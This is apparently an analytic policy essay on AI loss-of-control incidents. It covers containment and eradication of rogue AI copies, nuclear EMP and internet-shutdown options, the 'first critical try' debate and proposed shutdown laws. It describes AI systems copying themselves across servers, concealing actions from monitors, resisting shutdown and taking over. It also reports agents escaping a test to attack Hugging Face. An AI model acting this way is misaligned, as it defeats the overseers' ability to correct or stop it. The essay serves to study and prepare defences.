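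No government or company appears to have settled on when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found no clear threshold, and experts did not agree on the best warning signs. Detection relied mainly on the developers' own testing and monitoring, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory incident reporting and that developers rehearse their escalation procedures.

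Gruetzemacher's framework leaves detection and verification to other researchers, which is a serious gap. He argues that a response should still work reasonably well when detection is poor. That may be true of a circuit breaker, which needs only a reading outside its limits. It is much less plausible for an escalating response, because officials would have to justify enormous harm based on what they had detected.

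### Eradication before reconnection

Gruetzemacher wants responders to finish eradication, which he calls "threat neutralization", before they lift containment, since the threat could otherwise return when networks and power are restored. After an accident, eradication may be as simple as disabling the mechanism that let the systems interact. He suggests then restarting computers in a "safe mode" with limited functions until engineers have checked them. With an adversary, surviving copies could defeat the whole effort. Suppose 1,000 machines each hold a copy and each search has a 99.9% chance of finding it. The chance of finding every copy is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If each search had a 99.99% chance of success, the chance of finding every copy would rise to about 90%, but with a million machines it would be close to zero.

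Responders would also be under pressure, since the harm from containment grows with every week that networks or power stay off. A month without further activity would not prove they had found everything. According to Gruetzemacher, the surest remedy is to keep some containment in place indefinitely, for example by restoring power but not networks, or to replace the computers and network equipment entirely. He doubts that governments would do this unless the incident had already come close to threatening humanity's survival.

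Gruetzemacher considers containment enough for recovery to begin, even without complete eradication, although recovery would be harder and less likely to succeed. A country might bring back its water supply and hospitals while its data centres stayed closed. Such recovery without restoration might have to last for years.

He judges such a recovery by whether people can still change course, because it could rest on a mistake. One country might restore its electricity in a week by giving one agency permanent control of every network and data centre, while its neighbour takes a month but keeps its courts, its elections and several independent suppliers. If the agency has missed a copy of the AI system, or chosen a method that does not work, the neighbour is better placed to notice and try something else. Such an agency would also suit a ruler who wanted to stay in power.

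Recovery goals differ in whose options they protect. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, another RAND study, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to maximise "decisionmakers' long-term options", while Gruetzemacher's standard refers to humanity's options. These goals could conflict, since emergency powers that give leaders more options may leave everyone else with fewer.

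### Three options with worldwide reach

Most containment plans assume that responders can identify the machines an AI system is using. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what the United States could do alone, at short notice, if an AI system had spread worldwide and posed an imminent threat to human life and government. He examines specialised AI tools, a global internet shutdown and electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons, and doubts that any would work reliably.

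AI tools would do the least direct damage. One type, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue system needed. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue system and delete it. Defenders could give such a tool whole data centres to run on, while the rogue system would have to use whatever computing power it could find. But a tool strong enough to win might need so much independence that people lost control of it too. Vermeer considers an off switch for the digital vermin desirable but optional, partly because the rogue system might exploit it. Without one, the self-copying program might be impossible to shut down.

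Gruetzemacher would use these tools to eradicate the system after other measures have contained it, because the tools do not immediately cut off anything it needs. That seems the better use for them, since they would not have to act faster than the system.

An internet shutdown would stop copies of an AI system from spreading and coordinating, but it would not delete them. The internet has few central points of failure. The most promising target may be the lookup service that turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. But many other computers store its records, so most lookups would still work for about a day, and a capable AI system might not need a service built for human convenience. Physically disconnecting the busiest exchange points and undersea cables would disrupt most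 international traffic but leave many other routes.

Meanwhile, banks, hospitals, traffic systems and armed forces would lose services they rely on. Responders would also have to organise the eradication without the internet, which breaks the condition that they should not depend on the damaged system.

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse is the most extreme of Vermeer's options. A nuclear weapon exploded in space produces a burst of energy that can damage electronics on the ground. By his rough estimate, one explosion would strongly affect about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

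15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

The AI might survive even a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse about tenfold, and nobody can predict the effect on modern data centres without setting off a real pulse. It would probably do more damage to the power grid, which people need to feed themselves and fight back. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonation for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that using a pulse may not be a viable option, and that cutting power to particular data centres would be better wherever responders could identify them.

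Vermeer concludes from these weak results that governments should agree on joint responses before a crisis, because coordinated local shutdowns would probably do less harm than one country acting alone. He also concludes that if no good response exists, preventing such a crisis matters even more. Gruetzemacher largely agrees, but his support is not fully independent, since he was one of the two peer reviewers of Vermeer's paper and builds on Vermeer's work in his own.

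### Four rehearsals of an AI crisis

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises that RAND ran in 2025, in which 50 participants in four groups played senior members of the US National Security Council. All four groups faced the same scenario, in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the participants learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and have spread around the world.

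Uncertainty about the attacker dominated the first round. Participants considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to prepare for a confrontation around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly do both at once. No government was considering war during the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, yet the company learned whose agents had attacked it only four days after publicly disclosing the breach.

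Whoever was responsible for the attack, participants wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, isolate data centres the attacker might have compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they thought the government had little ability to shut down such machines. It would need the cooperation of the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. Participants also did not know which systems to switch off first.

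Once they learned that AI agents were responsible, all four groups looked for a way to counterattack and for backups of essential services. They also wanted a pre-established private channel to China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

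Two groups discussed what to ask of the public. Some participants wanted citizens to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that citizens would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Without an agreed message, people might destroy both.

The exercises show what experienced people would want in a crisis, but not whether it would work. Each lasted about two hours, and RAND wrote the scenario so that the agents spread widely before anyone identified them. Seventeen of the participants were current or former US officials, and most of the others were analysts. The participants' conclusion that the country lacks a plan is still credible, because several of them had held the kind of job that would involve carrying one out.

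### Turning "impossible" into "extremely costly"

Gruetzemacher's central proposal is to make changes before an incident so that a loss of control that would now be irreversible could be reversed, though at extreme cost. Experts would list the ways an AI system could put itself beyond human reach, then close them one by one. People would need to build systems that rely on physical and mathematical limits no intelligence can get around, but he does not think they would need to outwit a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

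In one of his examples, a rogue AI has taken over a million delivery and factory robots. If the robots can run indefinitely, people may never regain control. But suppose the hardware in each robot stops it after 24 hours unless it receives a new cryptographic authorisation, a digital permission that only a facility under human control can issue. People can then stop all the robots within a day by withholding authorisation. Hospitals and farms that use the robots would suffer badly, but they could recover.

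With a time limit of ten minutes on each permission, a rogue AI could do less damage, but a brief fault at the facility would stop every robot in the country. The facility would also be an attractive target for attackers and for anyone planning a coup. Dividing the authority among several independent institutions would reduce that danger, but an emergency stop would be slower if they all had to agree.

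Gruetzemacher's other example is electricity. Every large power plant and distribution network would have a fast, manual physical shutdown that no computer could override. Restarting would require two authorised people on site. An AI system could then run on grid power only as long as people allowed it. However, the AI might have its own power sources, so this measure would work only alongside others.

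Both examples are sketches, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that experts would need to refine them. They also depend on his assumption that systems secure today would remain secure against a superintelligence. Tighter control of equipment for engineering viruses could close off another route to catastrophe, though he expects this to be politically harder.

The same preparations might discourage an AI system from attempting a takeover, because it would be less sure of success. But Gruetzemacher notes that a system expecting its developer to replace it soon might take large risks anyway. Deterrence would also require people to be willing to use their most damaging measures, which is another reason to prepare food, medicine and backup power.

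He calls this work politically easier than slowing AI development, which is probably true of stockpiles and backups. But replacing the hardware in robots and power networks worldwide would be expensive, and a country that refused could leave an AI system somewhere to operate. The work would also have to start early. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports a common finding across its research that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives. AI companies have started on some of them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but researchers do not yet know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them.

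### The argument that people get only one chance

Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* sets out the basic objection to relying on recovery. An existential risk threatens to wipe out intelligent life from Earth or to permanently and drastically limit its potential. People usually handle dangers by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience. Bostrom argued that this cannot work for existential risks, because nobody would be able to apply the lesson afterwards. People must foresee such dangers and pay for prevention before one occurs.

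In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that engineers can experiment on weaker AI systems and correct what goes wrong. They object that these experiments all take place before an AI is powerful enough to defeat humanity, while the safeguards have to work after it is. Gaining that power may itself change how the AI behaves. An AI that cannot escape may cooperate because it has no better option, in which case its good behaviour would reveal little about what it would do if it could escape.

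The problem has been compared to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but they cannot retrieve the probe when something fails in space, and probes have failed despite careful testing. With AI, the "launch" would be the moment when a system became able to win against humans, and developers might not know it had happened.

If this is right, recovering from 80 incidents would not show that people could recover from the next one. It might even make matters worse by giving developers confidence in methods that only work on weak systems.

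### Christiano and Carlsmith on "first critical tries"

The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered an earlier version of the argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that developers must get alignment (making an AI pursue what people intend) right on the first "critical" try. But he argues that they can learn from failures before then, because researchers can create small versions of the expected failures and test which remedies work, as in other sciences.

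Despite his disagreement, Christiano is still worried about the danger. Because early failures are survivable, a company can patch the visible problem and build a stronger model without understanding what went wrong. He therefore thinks the lack of a second chance makes the problem much harder for institutions but has a smaller effect on the science.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether a critical try has to happen at all. It happens only if AI systems gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which means roughly that they could disempower humanity if they tried. He distinguishes four ways this could come about:

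1. A single AI system could take over without help from any other.
2. Several systems could take over by coordinating.
3. Many systems could seek power at about the same time, without coordinating, and together leave people powerless.
4. Many systems could do the same over a much longer period.

Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent the first situation and should try to ensure that no single system is ever in a position to take over. The others are harder to avoid if superhuman AI does much of the work in the economy. The last resembles the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, although their account does not require AI systems to seek power.

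His reply fits with Gruetzemacher's proposal, which also aims to remove the conditions for a decisive advantage. If a takeover attempt failed, people could survive it, learn from it and try again. But the preparations would have to be good enough before the attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that people would still have only one chance, at building the defences instead of at training the AI.

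### How alike weak and strong systems are

Much of the disagreement comes down to how far results from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Suppose that developers have tested a safeguard so thoroughly on weak models that they put its failure rate at 0.3%. They think there is a 70% chance that a much stronger model will behave in the same way. If it does not, the tests are irrelevant and the safeguard has an even chance of failing. All these numbers are invented. The overall chance of failure is

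0.7 × 0.003 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.152, or about 15%.

If ten times as much testing reduced the failure rate on weak models to 0.03%, the total risk would still be about 15%, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the results won't carry over to the strong model. If researchers could raise the chance of carryover from 70% to 95%, the risk would drop to about 3%.

Christiano thinks research can improve the odds, because developers can make a prediction from one generation of models, check it on the next and learn which methods keep working. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that every generation in such a series is still too weak to take over, so the methods are never tested on a model that could. A method that has worked across ten generations deserves more trust than one tested on a single model, but its record is weaker evidence if the next model is the first that could succeed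 in a takeover.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra provides evidence for both sides. An improvement failed to carry over even between closely related models, but the company discovered this in time to withhold the new model.

If AI improves gradually, developers will often be able to test a safeguard on a model only slightly weaker than the one it must contain. After a sudden jump, they would have to rely on evidence from a very different system.

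### Whether physical limits bind a stronger opponent

The other disagreement is about how much intelligence can achieve. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that a superintelligence would still have to obey the limits of physics, computation and information theory, and they reject the idea that it would be almost omnipotent. They name Yudkowsky and Soares's book as an example of the fatalism they oppose.

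Encryption relies on such a limit. A modern 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values. A computer that tried a trillion trillion keys every second would need more than 10^45 years to try them all. Greater intelligence would not make that search practical unless someone found a flaw in the mathematics. The robot authorisations would rely on the same kind of limit.

Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned that a much more capable opponent would find options its defenders did not know existed, though they do not claim that AI could break the laws of physics. A physical limit protects only the part of a system to which it applies. Similarly, encryption may be mathematically sound while the equipment that uses it has a fault, or the people who hold the key make a mistake.

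Gruetzemacher's partial answer is to close the routes that are certain to work, so that an AI would have to rely on steps that might fail. He does not expect to block every route. If a takeover required five such steps, each with an even chance of success, it would succeed with probability 0.5^5, or about 3%. If the AI was skilled enough to succeed at each step 90% of the time, the chance would be about 59%. The same defences could therefore be much less effective against a more capable AI.

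*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that infrastructure able to withstand a rogue superintelligence would also withstand one controlled by a criminal, a hostile state or a company. Such infrastructure would even remove the existential risk from open models, which nobody can recall once they are released. But this is a very high standard, and most of the world's infrastructure does not yet reliably keep out human criminals.

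Governments could start by having today's best AI systems attack copies of these safeguards in isolated laboratories. Engineers could then repair any safeguard that an AI got through. A more capable AI might later get through the others, so the laboratories would have to repeat the tests with each new generation of AI systems.

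## Shutdown orders for dangerous AI models: laws that assume the danger will pass

Gruetzemacher's escalating responses to a hostile AI system would need new legal powers. Members of Congress and officials in California have begun to draft the most basic one, the shutdown order, with which a government instructs a developer to slow, suspend or stop an AI system. Their proposals follow the usual response cycle, in which officials stop the model, the developer finds out what went wrong, and the model comes back once it is safe. This could work well for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but it would do little about copies running elsewhere.

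### The order of June 2026

The US government has already used powers designed for other purposes to force a company to withdraw its AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the department used its export control powers after reports that people could override Fable 5's safeguards, and it gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off every customer to make sure it complied. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks.

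The episode showed that a developer can withdraw a model quickly if it runs the model itself. The order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access too, probably because Anthropic had no fast way to check its users' nationality. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that export controls normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon. It also criticizes the two sides for settling the matter privately, which gave the next company no guidance, and calls on the department to publish its criteria.

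A law written for the purpose could solve both problems. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the June order when they introduced their bill in July. OpenAI had disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach two days earlier.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Lieu's office has published a draft dated 13 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The draft applies to a company that runs an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, offers the system to others, and earned at least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually.

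Each company would need to be able to stop its model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the model down. The department would also consider requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving work that depends on it to a backup.

A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. The bill lists four kinds:

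- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- unintended behaviour by the model that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the model of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

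If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that such an incident has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must then save the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed the order. The department also checks that the company has obeyed, by inspection if necessary.

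Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The higher fine would be about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that takes in $500 million a year, and about 15% of the daily revenue of one that takes in $50 billion. The largest developers could therefore afford to defy an order for some time, although the department could also ask the Attorney General to take them to court.

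### Gaps in the bill's trigger

The sponsors' press release, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The draft is narrower because it allows action only after an incident. An incident need not hurt anyone, since a model that hides its actions from monitors has caused one. But the department still could not act against a model that had behaved well so far, even if testers had found that it could help someone build a biological weapon.

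The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion is partly sensible, because a company that had to report every failure its testers provoked might test less. But the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The government could argue that structured testing ended when they reached the open internet, and OpenAI could reply that the whole run was a test. Congress could settle this by exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

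The 15-day deadline would be too long for an incident like that one. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its first alert on 27 June. If the company had recognised a covered incident that day, its report would have been due on 12 July, while the attack on Hugging Face was under way. A 48-hour deadline would have fallen on 29 June. That would have helped only if OpenAI's staff had understood the alert, but they decided at the time that the test could continue.

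### What California's report recommends

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made the largest developers build a kill switch. He reopened the question on 18 September 2026, after the summer's incidents (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in mid-November. Its official summary lists emergency shutdowns alongside state safety standards and independent testing throughout a model's development (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

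The developer would have to act first to contain a system that has gone wrong. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state's shutdown power would apply when companies refuse to do so. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds cases where they are unable to. Developers would draw up containment plans with their cloud providers for halting training and disabling agents. Independent specialists would regularly test the plans, including by checking whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

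UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu news agency, reports that officials could issue an emergency order only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to withdraw it when the imminent danger had passed, and the state's emergency office would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

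| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's report |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident has occurred | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of lost control |
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials, if the company does not act |
| Choice of measure | Proportionate to the incident | Least restrictive that removes the threat |
| Challenge | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, or to a federal appeals court within 60 days | Court review after the order takes effect |
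| End of the order | Not specified | When the imminent danger has passed |
| Reporting deadline | 15 days | 48 hours, or 24 for an imminent catastrophe |
| Afterwards | Compliance check and report to Congress | Investigation and new safety guidance |

California's version is better because officials could act before anyone was harmed and would eventually have to end the order. Under the federal bill, a petition to the Secretary does not pause the order, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the petition counts as denied. A company that repaired its model after three months would have missed both deadlines and would have no other way under the bill to ask for the order to end.

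But "imminent danger has passed" is a weak test for lifting containment, because danger can subside while its source remains. When OpenAI rebuilt its compromised server on 6 July, the immediate trouble seemed to be over, and agents were back on the internet two days later. A better test would be whether the developer has found and removed the cause.

### What an order can switch off

Both proposals assume that somebody can reach every running copy of the model. In the federal bill that is the company offering the service, and in California's plan it is the developer, with help from cloud providers. No order can recall open weights that other people have already downloaded. Al Bayan reports that California's own document includes an acknowledgment that a model already installed on independent servers is hard to disable.

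The federal bill partly covers this problem by counting a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, but the resulting order would still go to the company. If the model had already copied itself elsewhere, the company could switch off all its servers, truthfully confirm this and pass the inspection while the copy continued to run.

An order under the federal bill would contain a dangerous model without eradicating it, because the company must keep the weights. This is reasonable, since investigators need the weights to find out what went wrong, and the company needs them if the alarm turns out to be false. But somebody could steal the stored weights or put the model back into service too early.

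Officials must also be willing to give the order. If they discovered during the emergency that half the state's ambulance dispatchers relied on the model, they might hesitate for as long as the Post Office has with Horizon. The federal bill requires the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it sets the shutdown rules, but that would help only if hospitals and ambulance services had arranged a backup beforehand.

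### A court order first

Anthropic wants courts to decide whether the government can pause a dangerous AI model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* that the company wrote to Newsom on 15 October proposing that independent evaluators pass their findings to California's attorney general, who could ask a court to pause any model that might soon cause a catastrophe. The court could stop the model's release, its internal use, or further work on it. Anthropic has circulated a similar federal draft, in which the Commerce Department would make the request.

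This would protect developers from an order given in error or out of hostility. Anthropic has an interest in this protection, since the Trump administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts four months before the June order. But it would also delay shutdowns. The attack on Hugging Face spread across several clusters in less than 13 hours, and officials would have to gather convincing evidence before a judge could begin reviewing the case. Court approval seems right for blocking a release, which can usually wait a few days. For a model that is already causing harm, California's approach of acting first and going to court immediately afterwards is safer.

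Anthropic also told Newsom that all leading companies should be able to shut down their models quickly, but that a law that covers only shutdowns could give false comfort. Anthropic prefers narrower steps, such as turning off one agent or cutting off one customer's access. Five days later, OpenAI's recommendations supported shutdown controls but not court orders to block risky models.

Anthropic's federal draft would override certain state laws, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, so it might weaken California's plan. In June Anthropic had said states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". It is debatable whether its draft is strong enough. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill.

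### Banning the most dangerous systems

Unlike laws that assume the danger will pass, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit anyone in the United States from developing AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks, or that could destroy humanity or take away human control. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in September. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that companies would need a new federal department's approval to develop or release other advanced models. Some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

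If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a superintelligent system could prevent anyone from carrying out a shutdown order. A ban addresses that case, but it has to work before the system exists, so the new department would need to predict what a finished model could do from an unfinished one. The department would have no authority over developers abroad, which is why the bill also calls for international agreements. A ban would also give up whatever benefits a safe superintelligence might bring, unless Congress later repealed it.

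None of these proposals had become law as of the most recent reports on each. In late October, PRIA's bill-tracking page *AI Kill Switch Act* listed H.R. 9917 as still in committee, with 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans. The Sanders bill was also in committee in early November. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

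California's recommendations have no legal force, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Another federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is at an earlier stage. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, three House members released an outline on 19 November that includes a power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

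### Cato's case for an expiry date

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants states to limit emergency powers over AI before anyone is tempted to abuse them. Its main concern is the general emergency powers that governors already hold. Legislators wrote many of the laws granting these powers with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, and the laws let a governor suspend regulations or take over private property. A governor who declared an AI emergency could acquire all those powers at once, including many unrelated to the model.

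Cato would therefore require an objective trigger for an emergency declaration, such as a finding by independent technical experts that AI had disrupted the power grid. Public alarm or a company's unverified warning would not be enough. The declaration would lapse after a short period, perhaps 14 days, unless the legislature approved it. Every renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would also list the powers a governor could use in an AI emergency.

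Cato's examples come from the pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them, and Kentucky and Ohio passed limits of their own. These changes all came after governors had used the powers and opinion had divided along party lines.

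Hungary's six years of emergency rule support Cato's concern, as does the finding that democracies are more likely to erode during states of emergency. Hungary also shows that a parliamentary vote is a poor safeguard when the government controls parliament. A government with a loyal majority would find it harder to meet Cato's demand for fresh, independently checked evidence than to win a vote.

A fixed expiry date may lift containment too early. In July, OpenAI took ten days after its alert of the 19th to find the last running version of one family of models on its own computers. A 14-day order would have covered that search but expired long before OpenAI restarted its largest training run, 40 days after the alert. If a legislature was deadlocked on day 14, the model could go back online without anyone having decided that it was safe.

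States could let a governor's wider powers over people and property expire on a fixed date, but keep an order against one named model in force until the developer had removed the cause of the danger, with a court reviewing the order every two weeks. This would leave a governor little power to exploit, and a missed renewal vote could not release a dangerous system.

### The value of keeping a choice open

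In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why it can be worth delaying a decision such as building on wild land, which people can do later but cannot easily undo. If they expect to learn more, leaving the land alone has a value beyond its average results, because it lets them make a better decision once the information arrives.

The same reasoning applies to a suspicious AI model. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model is worth 100 to its users over its lifetime and has a 2% chance of containing a fault that will cause a failure with losses of 1,000. Stopping the model for a week reduces that value by 7. If investigators find the fault that week, the company retires the model and loses the remaining 93.

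| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Keep the model running | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 |
| Retire it immediately | 100 |
| Stop for a week and learn whether it is faulty | 7 + 0.02 × 93 = about 9 |
| Stop for a week, learn nothing and restart | 7 + 20 = 27 |

If officials could only keep the model running or retire it, they should keep it running. The one-week stop is better than either, but only because investigators learn something during it. Without that information, the stop is worse than letting the model run. The difference between the last two rows, about 18, is the value of the information. California's investigation comes after the emergency, when it can improve the response to the next one, but deciding whether to restart this model requires an investigation while the order is still in force. If the order expires before investigators finish, the stop would have the fourth row's result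 instead of the third's.

### How many false alarms are worth it

The earlier calculation about switching off the power also applies to a one-week stop. Take the simplest case, in which the stop always prevents the failure and the model then returns to service. The stop costs 7 and the failure would cost 1,000, so stopping pays if the chance of failure is above

7 ÷ 1,000 = 0.7%, or about one in 143.

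This is an easy decision for a single alarm, but it looks more expensive over a year. If 50 alarms lead to 50 stops, the total cost is 350. If one alarm in 50 is genuine, the stops prevent an average of one failure a year, saving 1,000. If only one in 200 is genuine, they prevent an average of one failure every four years, saving 250 a year, which is less than they cost.

A quick check could make the policy worthwhile in the second case. If investigators could dismiss 80% of false alarms within an hour without missing a genuine one, about ten alarms a year would lead to a stop. The policy would then cost about 70 in total and save the same 250. OpenAI's new 30-minute check on its most serious alerts serves this purpose.

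Narrower measures help too. If switching off one agent were enough and cost 1 instead of 7, officials could do it 50 times a year at a total cost of 50, and it would be worth doing even if only one alarm in 500 was genuine. This is the best argument for California's rule about the least restrictive measure, and for the narrow steps Anthropic prefers. The argument fails if the narrow measure doesn't stop the problem, as when OpenAI replaced a server but kept the same agents running.

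The result also depends heavily on the estimate of 1,000. If the failure would be permanent and officials put the loss at 100,000, even an alarm with a one in 14,000 chance of being genuine would justify a stop. With a high enough estimate, officials could justify leaving every model switched off.

### When stopping is also irreversible

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to this kind of reasoning in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He accepted that people should sometimes pay to keep their options open. But he argued that precautions can also cause irreversible losses, and that a rule that counts only the losses from going ahead will recommend too many precautions.

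Stopping a model for a week can permanently harm some of the people who depended on it, even though the company can restart it afterwards. If a hospital had been using the model to find tumours in scans, a week's delay could allow a few cancers to spread beyond treatment. If each stop carries a 0.1% chance of a permanent loss of 5,000, the average loss from a stop rises by 5, from 7 to 12, and the minimum chance of failure that justifies a stop rises from 0.7% to 1.2%.

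The two sides remain unequal despite Sunstein's objection. A hospital may lose patients during a week without its model, but if an AI system escaped, people might never be able to correct the mistake. The objection does mean officials should find out what a stop would do before they need to order one. If the hospital has practised switching to an earlier version of the model, one of the backups suggested in the federal bill, a stop will harm fewer patients and officials can act on weaker evidence.
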